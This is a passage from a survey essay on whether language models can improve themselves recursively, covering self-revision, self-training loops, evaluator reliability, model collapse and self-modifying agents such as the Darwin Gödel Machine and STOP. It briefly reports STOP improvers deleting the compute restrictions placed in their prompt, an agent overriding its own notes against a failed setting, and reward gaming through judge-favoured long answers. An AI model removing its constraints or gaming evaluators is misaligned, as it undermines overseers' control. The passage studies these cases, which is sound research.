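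Most writing doesn't come with a list of conditions to check it against. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, over up to four rounds of revision. Professional translators then assessed more than a million words from four of the models. Simply asking for a better translation raised the overall score for all four by 4.4 to 12.2 points, mostly through gains in fluency, style and terminology, but accuracy fell slightly for three of them. In a separate comparison of DeepSeek-V3's first and final versions, translators who had a preference chose the revised text for fluency 97.5% of the time. For accuracy, they preferred it in 37 of 40 passages for Spanish but only 14 of 27 for German.

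Unlike a human editor, who looks for the weak spots in a draft, the models made changes throughout the text, and they were no more likely to change words they had been unsure of than other words. The results depended on which model did the revising. On a 100-point automatic score, a weak model improved its own translations from 64.8 to 67.6 in four rounds, while a stronger model raised the same translations to 83.1 in one. When the weak model revised the stronger model's translations, the score fell from 85.7 to 75.9. Tan and colleagues conclude that revision pulls a text towards whatever the reviser would naturally write. If so, a model working alone soon reaches a limit on how much it can improve its text.

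### Reasoning models

Current reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and revise it without being asked. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports self-correction in roughly 21–55% of their responses, against 3–15% for comparable models not trained to reason this way. This difference alone may not be enough to refute Huang and colleagues.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and marked every point at which a model reached a possible answer. Over 90% of the reflection after the first possible answer confirmed the answer already reached, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. In total, this reflection made up 17–48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. These results probably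 understate the value of self-correction, because a mistake that the model catches before its first answer counts as part of the first try.

The visible text is also an unreliable record of how much a model corrects itself. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the chains of thought of DeepSeek's R1 family of models. On school mathematics, the models left the error uncorrected but still gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases, and they explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which used a different set-up, found explicit correction in 27% of cases. More revision isn't in itself a good sign. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 attempts by one small model at competition problems and found more backtracking in the failed attempts, especially towards the end. Hard problems may cause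 both the backtracking and the failure.

Asking a reasoning model to reconsider its answer yet again gains little. In the experiments of Tao and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 moved from 94.8% to 95.3% on the mathematics task and from 53.6% to 52.0% on questions about the order of events. The most recent test, *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), uses decisions from real research projects in which a senior scientist had overruled an AI agent. Five frontier models saw the agent's plan and the corrected one and chose which to pursue. The best result was 63.5%, against 73.4% for researchers new to the project. Reconsidering did not reliably help, and sometimes it led a model to switch from the better plan to the worse one. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept mostly cases on which the models' choices varied, so the scores on these 248 cases are weak evidence about research judgement in general.

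The 2023 finding therefore still holds, but more narrowly. Training has made models much better at using computation before they answer, which prompting could not achieve with the models of 2023. But that training typically relies on problems with checkable answers, so the outside evaluation took place during training. Once a model has answered, having it review its answer unaided is still unreliable unless the task contains its own check. Developers seem to have reached the same conclusion. According to Chen and colleagues, almost every new system in their survey bases its critique on something external, such as running the code, looking up a source or calling a solver.

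### Ten revisions, and revisions that are saved

The word "recursive" suits this loop in the programmer's loose sense, because each output becomes the next input. Whether it suits it in Good's sense depends on whether the reviser gets better at revising. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, ran a direct test. They had GPT-5.5, with its reasoning switched off, revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. In their notation,

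V*ₜ₊₁* = R(V*ₜ*),

where V*ₜ* is the text after *t* rounds and R is the model with its instructions. The text carries a subscript that counts the rounds. R has none, because it is the same reviser every time.

The edits shrank quickly. With the model's random variation at its minimum, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the tenth 0.03%, and abstracts stopped changing after an average of 2.6 rounds. At the normal setting, each round's edits were about 40% as large as the previous round's, until only small changes of wording and punctuation remained. The abstracts did improve, at least according to another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which preferred the tenth version to the original and to the first revision in all ten cases it judged.

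Here the designer never improves, just as an optimizing compiler doesn't improve when someone runs it again on the same code. Chalmers's example of gains that halve with each generation looks similar, but each machine in it is still a better designer than the last. *Reflexion* is closer to real recursion, since its notes can improve the next attempt, and a better attempt may lead to a better note. But the agent holds at most three notes, all about the current task. If the harness kept them permanently and used them on other tasks, that would be self-modification.

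Now suppose that a developer saves the finished abstracts and trains the model to write that way from the start. The weights change, so the model writes a better first draft in each new session, and its revised drafts could be used to train the next model. Snell and colleagues suggested this kind of loop when they proposed feeding the results of extra computation back into the model. The revised abstracts are self-generated training data. The gain lasts because of the training, which would also work with good examples the model had written at the first attempt.

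Training a model on reasoning that revisits its answers can improve its first answers more than its ability to revise them. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on the reasoning of stronger ones, keeping the amount of text equal but varying how many times the reasoning returned to its answer. Training on reasoning that did so six times instead of once raised final accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better revision for 0.3.

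## Models trained on data they generate

A model that sometimes produces good outputs can improve by training on them. The new information comes from the evaluator, which selects those outputs. Over the years researchers have left more of this process to the model, which at first generated only the solutions, then also the scores, and finally the problems too.

### Keeping the solutions that work

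*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts with a language model, a set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Each round has four steps.

1. *Attempt.* The current model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. *Filter.* A program compares each answer with the known one and keeps the reasoning only where the two match.
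3. *Hint.* Where the model failed, the program reveals the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model gets there, the program keeps that reasoning too and deletes the hint, as though the model had needed none.
4. *Train.* Training on everything kept produces the next model, which starts the next round.

In the final round on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model solved about 7,620 of the 9,741 training questions unaided and about another 830 with hints. The next model trained on the reasoning from those roughly 8,450 solutions, leaving out the remaining 1,300 questions. It learned to do reliably what its predecessor had managed only some of the time. It scored 72.5% on new questions, compared with 36.6% for the original model with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% for a model trained on the answers alone.

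Each round restarts training from the original weights, so improvements carry over only through the data. Even so, with 10,000 addition problems per round, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after the first round, and accuracy on sums of one to five digits reached 89.5% after 16 rounds.

The loop works only if the model starts with some ability, and the older GPT-2 had too little even for arithmetic. Without hints, the loop also stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because problems it never solves give it no training data. The filter checks only the final answer, and a guess among five options is right a fifth of the time, so some bad reasoning gets through. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied attempts to collect more successes, they got more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting model was worse.

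### Scoring without an answer key

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer to check against. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model score its own answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer out of five. It repeated the scoring three times and averaged the results to reduce noise. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, and the other two were discarded. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model to make answers like the higher-scoring one more likely and answers like the lower-scoring one less likely. The first such round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

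As judged by GPT-4, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. The model also became better at judging answers, although it had seen no new examples of judging. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 80.4% after the first of these rounds of training and to 81.7% after the second. This improvement matters more for recursion than the win rate does, because a better judge selects better data for the next round. But it is small compared with the earlier gain from 65.1% to 78.7%, which came from training on examples of judging.

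The average answer more than doubled in length during training, and automatic evaluators tend to favour longer answers, though Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models in a small blind comparison. The model did not improve at mathematics or logic, a weakness of such methods that *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes. Yuan and colleagues took this to mean that the training mainly helped the model use what it already knew. The process also relied on other models. A fixed model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared saved versions of the trained model to help decide when to stop training.

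### Setting the problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both sets and solves problems, and the programming language Python evaluates them. The model proposes a short program and an input. Python runs the program twice, rejects it if the results differ, and otherwise records the output. The model is then given part of the program, input and output, and must work out the rest. For example, given a program that doubles a number and adds one, and the output 11, it should find the input 5. Python can confirm this answer by running the program.

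The proposer's reward is designed to keep the problems useful. It is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of the model's attempts that succeed, except that problems the model always or never solves earn nothing. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves seven times earns 0.125.

The "zero" in the name refers only to the practice problems, since the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. A coding model with 7 billion weights started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, though it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 13.2 points for a model with 14 billion weights and 5.7 for one with 3 billion. Python checks the answers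 but not the reasoning behind them. A version built on Llama 3.1 occasionally wrote chains of thought that Zhao and colleagues found alarming.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also does without Python. It uses two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them, and treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. Each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 candidate questions and the Solver answers each ten times. A question stays in the training set only if three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one. Before a penalty for repetitive questions, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of answers that match, so it is highest when half of them do.

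Suppose six of the ten answers to a question are 42. The reward is 0.8, the question stays, and the Solver trains towards answering 42. It learns to give that answer reliably, instead of 60% of the time, whether or not 42 is right.

### Ranking the evaluators

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far a training loop can trust them. The more reliable ones cover fewer tasks.

| Evaluator | What a good score establishes | How it can mislead |
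|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof is valid | It covers only formally stated problems |
| Tests or running the code | The output was right in the cases tried | Code can pass the tests and still be wrong |
| Trained or prompted judge | Another model, or the same one, rated the answer highly | Training finds answers that the judge overrates |
| The model's own confidence or votes | The model tends to give this answer | The model may be consistently wrong |

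*Absolute Zero* belongs in the second row, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* in the third and *R-Zero* in the last. Checking answers against a key, as STaR does, is about as dependable as running the code, and both can accept a lucky guess. Chen and colleagues say the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the order of the rows, but they call this a qualitative pattern in the literature and have not measured it.

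*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It studies rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers, and shows that they all push the model to give its most frequent answers even more often. If the model gives an answer 60% of the time, that share rises towards 100%, whether or not the answer is correct. In the experiments, scores rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the fall depended more on the starting model than on the engineering. The model avoided this collapse when trained on small, specialised sets of problems, even where the answers it initially gave most often were all wrong. Scores also improved without collapsing in a preliminary test of self-verification, which relies on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. This matches the results on answer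 revision, where models reliably corrected themselves on problems that included a way to check the answer.

But a stronger evaluator doesn't always lead to a better score. Huang, Yu and colleagues tried *R-Zero* and *Absolute Zero* on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. *R-Zero*, which checks answers by vote, scored 49.9% in mathematics, while *Absolute Zero*, which uses the much stronger check of running Python, scored 46.4%. *R-Zero* had practised on mathematics and *Absolute Zero* on code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluator. It suggests, though, that practising on the right subject can make up for a fair number of wrong labels, at least for a few rounds.

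A sound evaluator doesn't guarantee stable training either. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, a model trained on code with a genuine pass-or-fail check. Its score climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Two standard techniques for keeping a model close to an earlier version did not prevent the collapse.

### How the loops break down

The best-known failure is model collapse. The standard reference is a paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, who found, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare cases and degenerate. For example, if one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and a model has learned this frequency exactly, there is a 37% chance that a thousand sentences it writes will never mention the disease (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If that happens, a successor trained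 only on those sentences would contain no information about the disease, and neither would any later model trained the same way.

The usual reply is that nobody has to train this way. Mixing real data into each round keeps restoring rare cases, and an evaluator adds outside information by removing errors, though it can't restore what the model never writes. Chen and colleagues agree for practical systems but accept that a loop with no outside input degrades, as some theoretical results also hold. Nobody knows how little outside data would be enough. *R-Zero* suggests that real data helps, since adding problems with human-written labels to the Solver's training gave higher scores on all ten tests than using its own data alone. The experiment did not check whether the gains also lasted longer.

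Self-confirming loops are a separate problem. When the same model writes and judges the answers, it has the same blind spots in both roles, and the loop most strongly rewards the mistakes it is most confident about. Huang, Yu and colleagues saw something like this when they had a single model play both Challenger and Solver. After one round, 63% of its labels were correct, compared with 71% when two separate models played the roles. By the third round, the figures had fallen to 33% and 49%. The single model's performance peaked after the first round.

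Loops also lose diversity. When one type of problem brings a high reward, the proposer is trained to keep setting it, and the solver then trains on a narrow range of problems. *R-Zero* uses a repetition penalty to prevent this, lowering the reward when questions in a batch resemble one another. Removing the penalty reduced the average mathematics score from 49.1% to 45.8%.

### How long the gains last

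In *R-Zero*, models usually improved for three rounds at most. The version with 0.6 billion weights peaked after the first round. The version with 4 billion scored 48.1%, 48.4% and 49.1% in mathematics after its first three rounds, then dropped to 46.5% after the fourth. Among the smaller models that Huang, Yu and colleagues tested for this decline, the larger ones declined later, but they still declined.

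Wrong labels seem to explain only part of the decline. The majority vote becomes less reliable as questions get harder, and the share of labels that matched GPT-4o's answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. But the smallest model began to decline while about 71% of its labels were still correct, and the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that some form of model collapse also contributes. A drop in the training score alone would not be a sign of collapse, because harder questions can also lower the score. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on the same code, the Solver's score falls sharply whenever a batch of harder questions arrives.

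The project page for *R-Zero* gives the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics average as 49.2% before training and 53.4%, 53.8% and 54.7% after each of three rounds, so the first round produced about three-quarters of the improvement. Training the Solver on questions from a Challenger that had not been trained raised the average to 51.9%, so about half of the total gain required no improvement in the Challenger.

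Loops that check the model's answers against known correct ones have run for more rounds. STaR ran for 16 rounds on arithmetic and more than 36 for its best results on school mathematics, where it reached only 10.7% accuracy. Rounds differ too much in size between methods for a strict comparison. None of these experiments shows gains that grow from round to round, which an intelligence explosion would require.

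### What improves, and what people still choose

One round of any of these methods has the form

M*ₜ₊₁* = T(E(M*ₜ*)),

where the model M*ₜ* writes the data, the evaluator E selects from it, and the training method T turns the selection into the next model. In answer revision the reviser stayed the same while the text changed. Here the model that writes the data improves, which is recursion in a more demanding sense. When the model also scores its answers or sets its problems, those parts improve with it. T stays fixed. People wrote the reward formulas, chose to keep questions with three to seven matching answers, and set the number of training steps.

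Good's argument depends on the machine getting better at designing machines, and getting better at solving equations does not necessarily make it a better designer. None of the loops above gives the model practice at designing training, which involves, for example, noticing that a reward favours long answers or that a model has trained too long on the same examples.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*, call one version of this gap "scientific amnesia": a company keeps retraining its model, but the training process learns nothing from one campaign about how to run the next. The Meta researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model on three sets of coding problems in turn, with each campaign starting from the previous result. They compared five programs for choosing the training settings: one picked at random, one followed a fixed schedule, one reused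 the best settings from similar campaigns, one used a standard statistical search, and one combined a memory with a small language model that reasoned about past results. With four of the five, the best score was lower in the third campaign than in the first. Only the fixed schedule, which does not learn from experience, improved, from 56% to 69%.

The concept is more convincing than these numbers. Each chain ran once, and the three sets differed in difficulty, so a lower score on the third may not mean a worse model. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment two or three times per program, only two of the five programs declined, reusing old settings worked best, and the programs were not statistically distinguishable. They claim only a diagnosis, but they propose a good test, which is to check whether a round of training makes the next round easier as well as whether it improves the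 current model.

AI agents that run experiments can show the same forgetfulness more plainly. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that ran at least six experiments with 100 passes through the training data, all of which failed. The agent had written instructions that this setting did not work and should not be tried again, but it tended to reason that the circumstances were different this time.

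There is still a serious case that the gap can close. Researchers have already automated one part of the loop after another, and the part they still mostly do themselves is choosing the training method. Choosing well requires programming, mathematics and the ability to interpret results, and the first two are the skills these loops train best. The evaluator can improve too. Yuan and colleagues' model kept improving as a judge without any new examples of judging, and in *J-Zero* (2026) a judge evolves alongside the question-setter and the solver. Other systems already choose some of their own weight updates.

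The difficulty is getting feedback. Python can check an answer in a fraction of a second, but testing a training method takes a whole training run, and the result of one run may be inconclusive. Lin and colleagues could not tell which of their five programs was best, and a model trying to learn from the same results would have had the same trouble.

A system called A-Evolve-Training shows that this need not be fatal. Chen and colleagues report that it ran the later stage of training for a 30-billion-weight model through four rounds over several weeks with no person involved. It proposed changes to the data and the method, launched the runs and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while the external one stayed flat, and it began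 to count a high internal score against a candidate, a kind of judgement about training that the simpler loops never make. People still set the goal and the range of changes it could try, and a leaderboard score doesn't measure whether the new model would run the next training campaign better than the old one.

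## Systems that change their own code, weights or architecture

Systems that modify themselves come closest to the machine Yudkowsky imagined, which examines and rewrites its own workings. An AI agent could rewrite its code, its weights or its architecture, and some of these are much easier to change than others.

- The *harness* is ordinary code and text. A model can read it, edit a line, try the result within minutes and restore the old version if the edit fails.
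- The *weights* are too numerous for people or models to edit usefully one by one. A system has to change them through training, so it can choose the lessons but can't dictate the outcome.
- The *architecture* is the layout of the network: how many layers it has, how they connect and what each one computes. Existing weights fit the existing layout, so a new layout usually needs more training before it works.

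### Proof before change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program, the Gödel machine, that could in principle rewrite all of its software. It starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. It also has a set of axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and what counts as success. It then works in three steps.

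1. *Search.* The proof searcher runs small programs that build proofs. They can also write a candidate replacement for any part of the machine's code.
2. *Prove.* The searcher looks for a proof that making the replacement now has higher expected value than leaving the code as it is.
3. *Switch.* Once it has a proof, the machine makes the replacement, which may include a new proof searcher.

One of Schmidhuber's examples is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine only has to prove that the time saved over its lifetime exceeds the short time the switch takes, without calculating how much the rewrite is worth. If the machine kept its current code, it would continue searching for other rewrites, so the proof also establishes that switching now beats waiting for something better. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, but it is optimal relative to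 the axioms, definition of success and search method that the machine started with.

No one has built a full Gödel machine. Part of the reason is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Because the machine must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it, it would have to pass over some good rewrites even with unlimited time. A bigger obstacle in practice is that useful changes to real AI systems rarely come with proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gets a new testing tool. The tool looks helpful, but it may confuse the agent on some tasks, depending on how the agent's model was trained, and no one has axioms that capture this effect.

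A test can replace proof, but it can be wrong. If a test passes a useless change 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 useless changes gets through is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a limit on the risk of error across the whole series of changes and divides that limit among the individual changes. This method accepts fewer useless changes, but it needs more testing and misses some real improvements.

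### An improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with an "improver", a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some other program and returns the one that scores highest. They then gave the improver its own code to work on. Its score was the average quality of the solutions it produced on a set of sample tasks. Leaving out the scoring, one round has the form

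I*ₜ₊₁* = I*ₜ*(I*ₜ*).

STOP is recursive in the demanding sense because its improver changes from one round to the next, unlike the reviser in answer revision or the training method in self-training. But the language model that the improver calls and the scoring stay the same.

Average performance on a puzzle about noisy strings of bits rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One of GPT-4's improvers also did well on tasks not used in its development. On one of these, a type of satisfiability problem, it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original improver.

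Zelikman and colleagues write in their abstract that "this is not full recursive self-improvement", because the language models themselves do not change. They instead use the phrase "recursively self-improving code generation". They first put restrictions on computation in the improver's prompt, but later rounds deleted them, so they moved the restrictions into the scoring function, which the improver could not rewrite.

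Gödel Agent edits its own program while the program is running. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it reads its current code, measures its performance, writes replacement functions and then calls its decision procedure again, which it may have just rewritten. A version restricted to GPT-3.5 outscored every other system in the comparison on four benchmarks. Despite its name, Gödel Agent relies on measured performance and proves nothing about its changes.

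### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, which begins with a single simple one. Each round adds at most one more.

1. *Choose a parent.* A program picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. *Propose a change.* A reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, typically reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests a general improvement.
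3. *Edit.* The parent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. *Test.* The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough it attempts about 50 more, and the best agents on one benchmark attempt 200.
5. *Keep.* An agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing a parent is proportional to

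1 / [(1 + *e*^(−10(*s* − 0.5))) × (1 + *c*)],

where *s* is the share of tasks it solved and *c* is its number of offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth, if neither has any offspring yet. Its first offspring halves its weight. Weak agents thus keep a small chance, which matters because the best agent's ancestors included some that scored lower than their own parents.

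After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better measure of the improvement, because choosing the best of many agents on a small test favours those that were lucky or happened to suit that test.

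The changes were ones a software engineer might make. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while its descendants could view chosen lines and replace a single passage. The descendants also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. These gains didn't depend on one model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19.0% and the evolved one scored 59.5%. One run took about two weeks.

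The underlying models' weights, the tests, the rules for choosing parents and the step that proposed changes all stayed fixed. The agents ran in a closed-off environment (a sandbox) with strict time limits. People were on the loop, meaning they monitored the changes but did not approve each one.

### Did the agents become better at editing?

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so the editor never improved. The other had no archive, and each working agent replaced the one before it. Both controls did worse than the full system, which Zhang and colleagues took as evidence that self-improvement and the archive both matter.

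A later analysis of the public logs casts doubt on the first half of that conclusion. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reasoned that if the system was learning from a failure, the resulting edit should fix that failure more often than it fixes the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the failure that had prompted them, compared with about 16 expected by chance. A typical edit on SWE-bench fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six, and better agents did not make better edits.

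Selection could still have raised the scores by keeping edits that happened to help. To check, Rong He simulated the SWE-bench runs with edits that varied in quality but had no effect on average.

| Version | Best score in the actual run | Median best score in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% |
| Original agent makes all edits | 39% | 44% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% |

The simulation's settings came from the same runs, so it shows only that selection could by itself explain the results. The test also can't detect an edit that helps with every failure equally, and the logs contain just one run of each version per benchmark. The one measurable benefit of self-editing was that agents produced working offspring more often when they edited themselves than when the original agent edited them. Still, if selection produced most of the improvement, the Darwin Gödel Machine resembles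 evolution, Yudkowsky's example of a weakly self-improving process, more than it resembles his seed AI.

Some successors try to use better information when selecting or editing agents. Zhou and colleagues describe the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which evaluates a branch of the archive by how well its descendants perform, because a high-scoring agent may not produce good descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets an agent compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage before editing its own code.

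### Editing the editor

In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the system can also edit the procedure it uses to propose changes. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that rewrites both agents. The researchers let hyperagents evolve on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze the evolved meta agents and gave each 50 rounds to build an agent for a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

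Median accuracy after 50 rounds was 63% when both the meta agent and the task agent were carried over from the earlier jobs, 62% with only the meta agent, 10% with only the task agent, and zero with neither. The meta agents had added tools for tracking scores across generations and a memory of what had worked. One entry contained a note that an earlier change to the paper reviewer had overcorrected, and a plan for a more moderate one.

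This is better evidence of recursion than a rising test score, because it measures how well the system improves other agents. But the starting agents scored zero because their answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from fixing that. The advantage also nearly disappeared over a longer run in which the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

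The tests and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve too, but a new evaluator must first pass a check against an outside standard that it can't influence. Few systems go even as far as hyperagents. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that act in physical or virtual worlds, found that most of the work it reviewed improves the agent without changing the improvement process.

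### Stronger models, simpler loops

Newer models may depend less on selection. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave four models a bare harness of 49 lines. In each of five rounds, a model attempted 60 tasks, read the full records and edited the harness it was running on. A new version had to pass basic engineering checks, but it didn't have to score higher than the old one.

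The harnesses that GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 wrote for themselves scored about 5 percentage points higher than the original on new tasks from the same benchmarks, level with the engineer-built Codex and Claude Code. Three separate runs with GPT-5.6 Sol each gained more than 4.5 points. Without its archive, the Darwin Gödel Machine also kept every working edit, but it rose only from 20% to 23% in 80 rounds. The comparison is loose, since Xu's models saw far more evidence before each edit, and a 49-line harness leaves easy improvements to find, such as cutting off overlong outputs.

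Weaker models did worse in Xu's experiment. GLM-5.3-Flash gained about 2 points, too few to rule out chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna finished below its starting score. These results seem to conflict with *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), which reports that models of intermediate ability benefit most from an evolved harness and that mid-sized models propose edits about as well as the strongest ones. The strongest models still benefit, however. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), six of them improved their own harnesses and gained an average of 7.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work.

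Matching a good human-built harness saves engineers' time, but it is a long way from an intelligence explosion. A harness mostly helps a model use the abilities it already has, so the gains should run out unless the model improves too.

### Changing the weights

Test-time training updates a model's weights while it is in use. It has been used on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The harness rotates and flips the grids to make more examples, briefly trains the model on them and then prompts it for the answer. These updates are normally temporary. According to Chen and colleagues, they last for a session, whereas changes to a harness can accumulate indefinitely.

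*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method that gives the model more control over the update. SEAL trains a model to write "self-edits", which are training examples or settings for its own next update. The model learns the contents of a passage in four steps.

1. *Write.* The model reads the passage and lists statements that follow from it. It does this several times.
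2. *Update.* A training program makes a separate copy of the model for each list and trains the copy on it.
3. *Test.* Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. *Reinforce.* The original model trains on the list that led to the best answers, so that it writes more lists like it.

STaR kept reasoning that led to correct answers. SEAL keeps text that a model learns well from, and so practises a small part of the skill of training models. Zweiger and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-weight model from Alibaba, which got these shares of the questions right:

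| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own statements, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own statements, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds of practice, the small model wrote slightly better lessons for itself than GPT-4.1 wrote for it. Further rounds helped less. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose the extra examples and training settings for ARC puzzles, and its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. That test used only eight puzzles, selected because the model could solve them with the right settings, and it solved all eight when people chose the settings.

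Forgetting is the main obstacle to accumulating such updates. When the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. Training did not reward the model for retaining what it knew, so a better method might reduce the loss. SEAL is also slow, since judging a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and it needs a set of questions and answers for every passage.

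A self-edit could in principle be any program. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that self-edits in both papers can specify only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then uses to update the weights. The model can choose what it trains on and some of the settings, but it can't invent a new way of learning.

### Replacing part of the network

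None of these systems changed the architecture of its own model. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite the scripts used to train their models, but left this for future work because of the cost and complexity. Programs have designed architectures for other networks for years, a technique called neural architecture search. The designing program's own architecture stays the same, so this is closer to automated AI research.

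A model with 60 layers might, however, design a replacement for its thirtieth layer, install it and keep working with its memories and goals intact. In the simplest case, the new layer produces exactly the same outputs as the old one in half the time. This preserves everything the model learned, because the other layers receive the same numbers as before. But the model becomes only a little faster, as a compiler does when someone runs it on its own code.

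To make the model more capable, the new layer has to produce different outputs. The later layers were trained to work with the old outputs, so the network will probably need more training. SEAL's results show that further training can damage what a model already knows.

Memories stored outside the network, such as notes in a file, are easier to keep because they belong to the harness and would survive even a complete change of model. Goals are harder to preserve. A Gödel machine's goal is an explicit formula, which the machine can replace only after proving that the change is better by the old formula. A neural network has no such formula, so people would have to judge from its behaviour and internal workings whether its goals had survived. A coding benchmark would not be enough, because a replacement could score higher and still have lost the original goals.

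Training a new model from scratch avoids the problem of preservation, because the new network starts with random weights and gets its knowledge from data. But developers often take an existing model's weights, change some of them and train further, which is much like the layer replacement. Whether the result is called "the same model" or "a successor" therefore matters less to the risk than what carried over, how anyone checked, and whether the changed system resumed operation immediately or only after a person approved it.

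Researchers have demonstrated parts of this scenario separately. Agents have rewritten the code that runs them, a model has learned to write useful lessons for itself, and hyperagents have carried better methods of improvement from one job to another. None of the systems here has redesigned its own network, made a long series of changes to its weights without forgetting, or been shown to keep the same goals.

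## AI systems that do AI research

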